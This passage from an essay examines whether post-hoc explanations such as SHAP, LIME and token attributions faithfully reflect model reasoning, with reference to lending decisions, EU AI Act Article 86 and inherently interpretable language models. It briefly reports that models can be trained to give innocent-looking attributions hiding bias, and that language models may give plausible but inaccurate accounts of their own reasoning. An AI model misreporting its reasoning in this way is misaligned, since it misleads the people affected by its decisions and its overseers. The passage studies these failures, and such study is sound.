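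Babic and Cohen reply that people who ask why they were turned down want the motivating reason. They imagine a man who is rejected after a date, supposedly for being under six feet tall, and later sees the person who rejected him dating someone who is 5′8″. It would not help him to hear that height is a permissible reason to reject people in general.

The reply is stronger when the hidden reason is illegitimate. A bank that refused an applicant because of her race could truthfully cite her low income. Accepting any legitimate justification would let the bank hide the discrimination that the right to an explanation is partly meant to expose. Fleisher agrees, although he defends post-hoc methods. He writes that if a bank tells an applicant her income was too low, that had better be what drove the decision, or the bank has failed to respect her right to an explanation.

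American administrative law has a similar rule for public bodies. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, so the agency's lawyers cannot defend it with a better reason they thought of later. A post-hoc attribution would be poor evidence of compliance with such a rule unless someone had shown that it accurately described the model's computation.

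Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of the decision. It covers high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, where the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, with those for credit scoring postponed to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties, so it is less clear how far the postponement affects it. The article does not prescribe a technical method. A SHAP list might help a bank state the main elements of a decision, but the same list could describe an AND rule or an OR rule, and the applicant would need to know which one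 she was contesting.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model's reasoning is free of bias, partly because a developer can train a model to produce innocent-looking attributions. They describe two hypothetical loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. Both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. A check of outcomes would reveal no problem, but they argue that the reasoning is biased. Their claim is only about certification, so an attribution that shows a model relying on race can still be a good reason to investigate.

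Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models where these are good enough, but admit that such models can be less accurate. In their law school example, a straight-line rule misclassified nine of 150 students and the neural network misclassified six. A school could reasonably accept three more errors for a rule that every applicant can read. In cancer diagnosis, a similar loss of accuracy might be unacceptable.

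### Do attributions improve decisions?

In the fraud case reviews that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues studied, Shapley values made people more confident but no more accurate. This is the clearest recent measurement in fraud detection, a field close to lending, and it weakens the case for using attributions as imperfect reasons that still improve decisions. For a bank, more confidence without more accuracy is worse than no effect, because a confident reviewer has less reason to recheck a doubtful case.

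People who use explainers rate them much more favourably. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues (2026), 44.1% said explanations had helped their project significantly and 32.4% said moderately, but only 11.8% had carried out a user study to check. The respondents were judging whether tools they had chosen were worthwhile, and the survey did not measure any decisions.

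Both results may be right, since they concern different tasks. An attribution can expose a fault that affects many predictions without helping anyone decide whether a particular prediction is correct. The fraud analysts had to judge individual cases. The survey's respondents mostly wanted to find patterns in data, increase trust or debug a model, and only 8.8% mentioned complying with regulations. The students who saw LIME's highlighted snow in 2016 were also judging a model, and they became more suspicious of a bad one.

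Moshkovitz and her co-authors found that such measurements are rare in machine learning research. Of the conference papers that they had a language model classify, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. They checked only 25 of the model's answers, and 88% of those matched a human reading. They did not include conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. They also report that 38.2% of the survey's respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow. They think people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them.

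### Tokens in language models

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token attribution gives each token in the input a number for its effect on a chosen output token. The simplest version removes one token at a time:

αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without token i)

Here ℓ is the score the model gives the output token before converting its scores into probabilities. The formula assumes that the model responds sensibly to a missing token, but an ordinary language model may not, because its training texts had no missing tokens.

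Tests of token attributions have given mixed results. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) report that whether such a method is faithful depends on both the task and the model, so a method that is faithful for one language model may not be for another. They don't consider built-in explanations a safe alternative. Some older networks compute attention weights, which show how much each position contributes to a weighted sum, and researchers read them as the importance of each word. But earlier layers may already have mixed information from several words into each position, so weights that describe the sum correctly can still misstate the importance of the words.

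Asking the model for its reasons is no more dependable than using an attribution. Puli and colleagues found that Llama 3's lists of the words it had relied on were often incomplete. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may also give a plausible account of steps it did not take.

A 2026 paper from the company Guide Labs traces these failures to training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that post-hoc methods cannot guarantee faithfulness, because ordinary training rewards accurate predictions and gives the model no reason to respond meaningfully when an explainer removes something. They define a faithful attribution by two conditions:

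- Agreement: the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model.
- Validity: the model's training covered the altered inputs or internal states that the intervention creates.

By this definition, a gradient fails on agreement if the model curves too sharply over changes of the size the user cares about. SHAP fails on validity if its replacement tokens produce text unlike anything in the training data.

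Their remedy is to change the training. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing texts in which a special mask has replaced some of the tokens. An explainer can then use the same mask to remove a token, and the model has seen many such inputs before. The model also passes its internal state through a layer of labelled concepts, whose contributions add up to the output score together with an unexplained remainder:

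ℓ = Σ (contribution of each concept) + remainder

The company reports that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This suggests that the design does not greatly reduce performance. However, the result comes from the model's developers and does not test whether the attributions are right.

Training with masks also doesn't solve the AND/OR problem. Suppose either adjective in the review "The plot was dull and the acting was poor" is enough for the model to call it negative. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so each gets a score of about zero. These scores match the effect of removing one word, since the formula defines them that way, but they don't predict the effect of removing both. Shapley values of 0.5 each correctly predict the effect of removing both words but are wrong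 about removing either one alone. Madsen, Ismail and their co-authors allow for this by defining faithfulness relative to a chosen set of interventions, so a claim that an attribution is faithful has to name that set.

Masking a word may also fail to remove the information it carries. A model trained to fill gaps may infer the missing word from the words around it, so masking it will have little measured effect even if the model relies on the word when it is present.

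Only part of a network with a concept layer is interpretable, a limit the 2024 paper had already identified in other built-in explanations. The sum shows exactly how much the concept "sports" added to the output score, but not why the ordinary network underneath detected sports in the text. The label can also be incomplete. Madsen, Ismail and their co-authors give the example of a "sports" variable that carries hidden information about gender. Its contribution would be numerically exact, but a reader would still get the wrong idea of what had influenced the output.

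"Cannot guarantee" is also a weaker claim than "cannot succeed". A post-hoc attribution for an ordinary language model can agree with careful experiments on that model, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that such methods can succeed in principle. Its argument rules out assuming agreement without doing the experiments.

### Where a wrong answer is cheap

The best argument for continuing to use LIME and SHAP is that researchers can test what the attributions suggest. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* gives the example of drug discovery, where researchers use attributions to pick out regions of a genetic sequence that may be responsible for some behaviour, such as producing a protein. The attribution does not need to establish the connection, because a laboratory experiment will do that. If one suggestion in five holds up, where random choice would give one in fifty, the method saves a great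 deal of work even though it is usually wrong.

The same applies to debugging. A developer who sees snow highlighted in a picture of a wolf may suspect that the model relies on the snow, and can check by running the model on pictures of wolves on grass. The attribution only has to be good enough to suggest the right test.

Attributions may also reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Fairness metrics compare groups defined in advance. They would miss an automated hiring system that accepted only people with programming experience for a hospital job entering patient data, or one that rejected clerks who had not mentioned floor-buffing. Madsen, Lakkaraju and their co-authors cite these real cases as examples of unforeseen bias that explanations could reveal. However, people investigating hiring practices found them, so the cases are better evidence that such a tool is needed than that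 LIME or SHAP would work. Once someone has found a suspicious feature, an ordinary metric can measure how many applicants it affected.

Even Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, accept in a 2026 paper that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for understanding large language models. That is a reason to use them with checks, since the lack of an alternative doesn't make an attribution more accurate.

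This defence works better for false alarms than for omissions. A developer who follows up a misleading attribution wastes a few hours. If the attribution leaves out the feature that matters, the developer has nothing to follow up, and the fault stays in the model. The defence also depends on someone being able to run the check. An applicant who receives only the list cannot do so, but the bank's developers can resubmit the refused application with the missed payments removed, then with the debt reduced, then with both changes, to find out whether the model combines the two factors with an AND or an OR.
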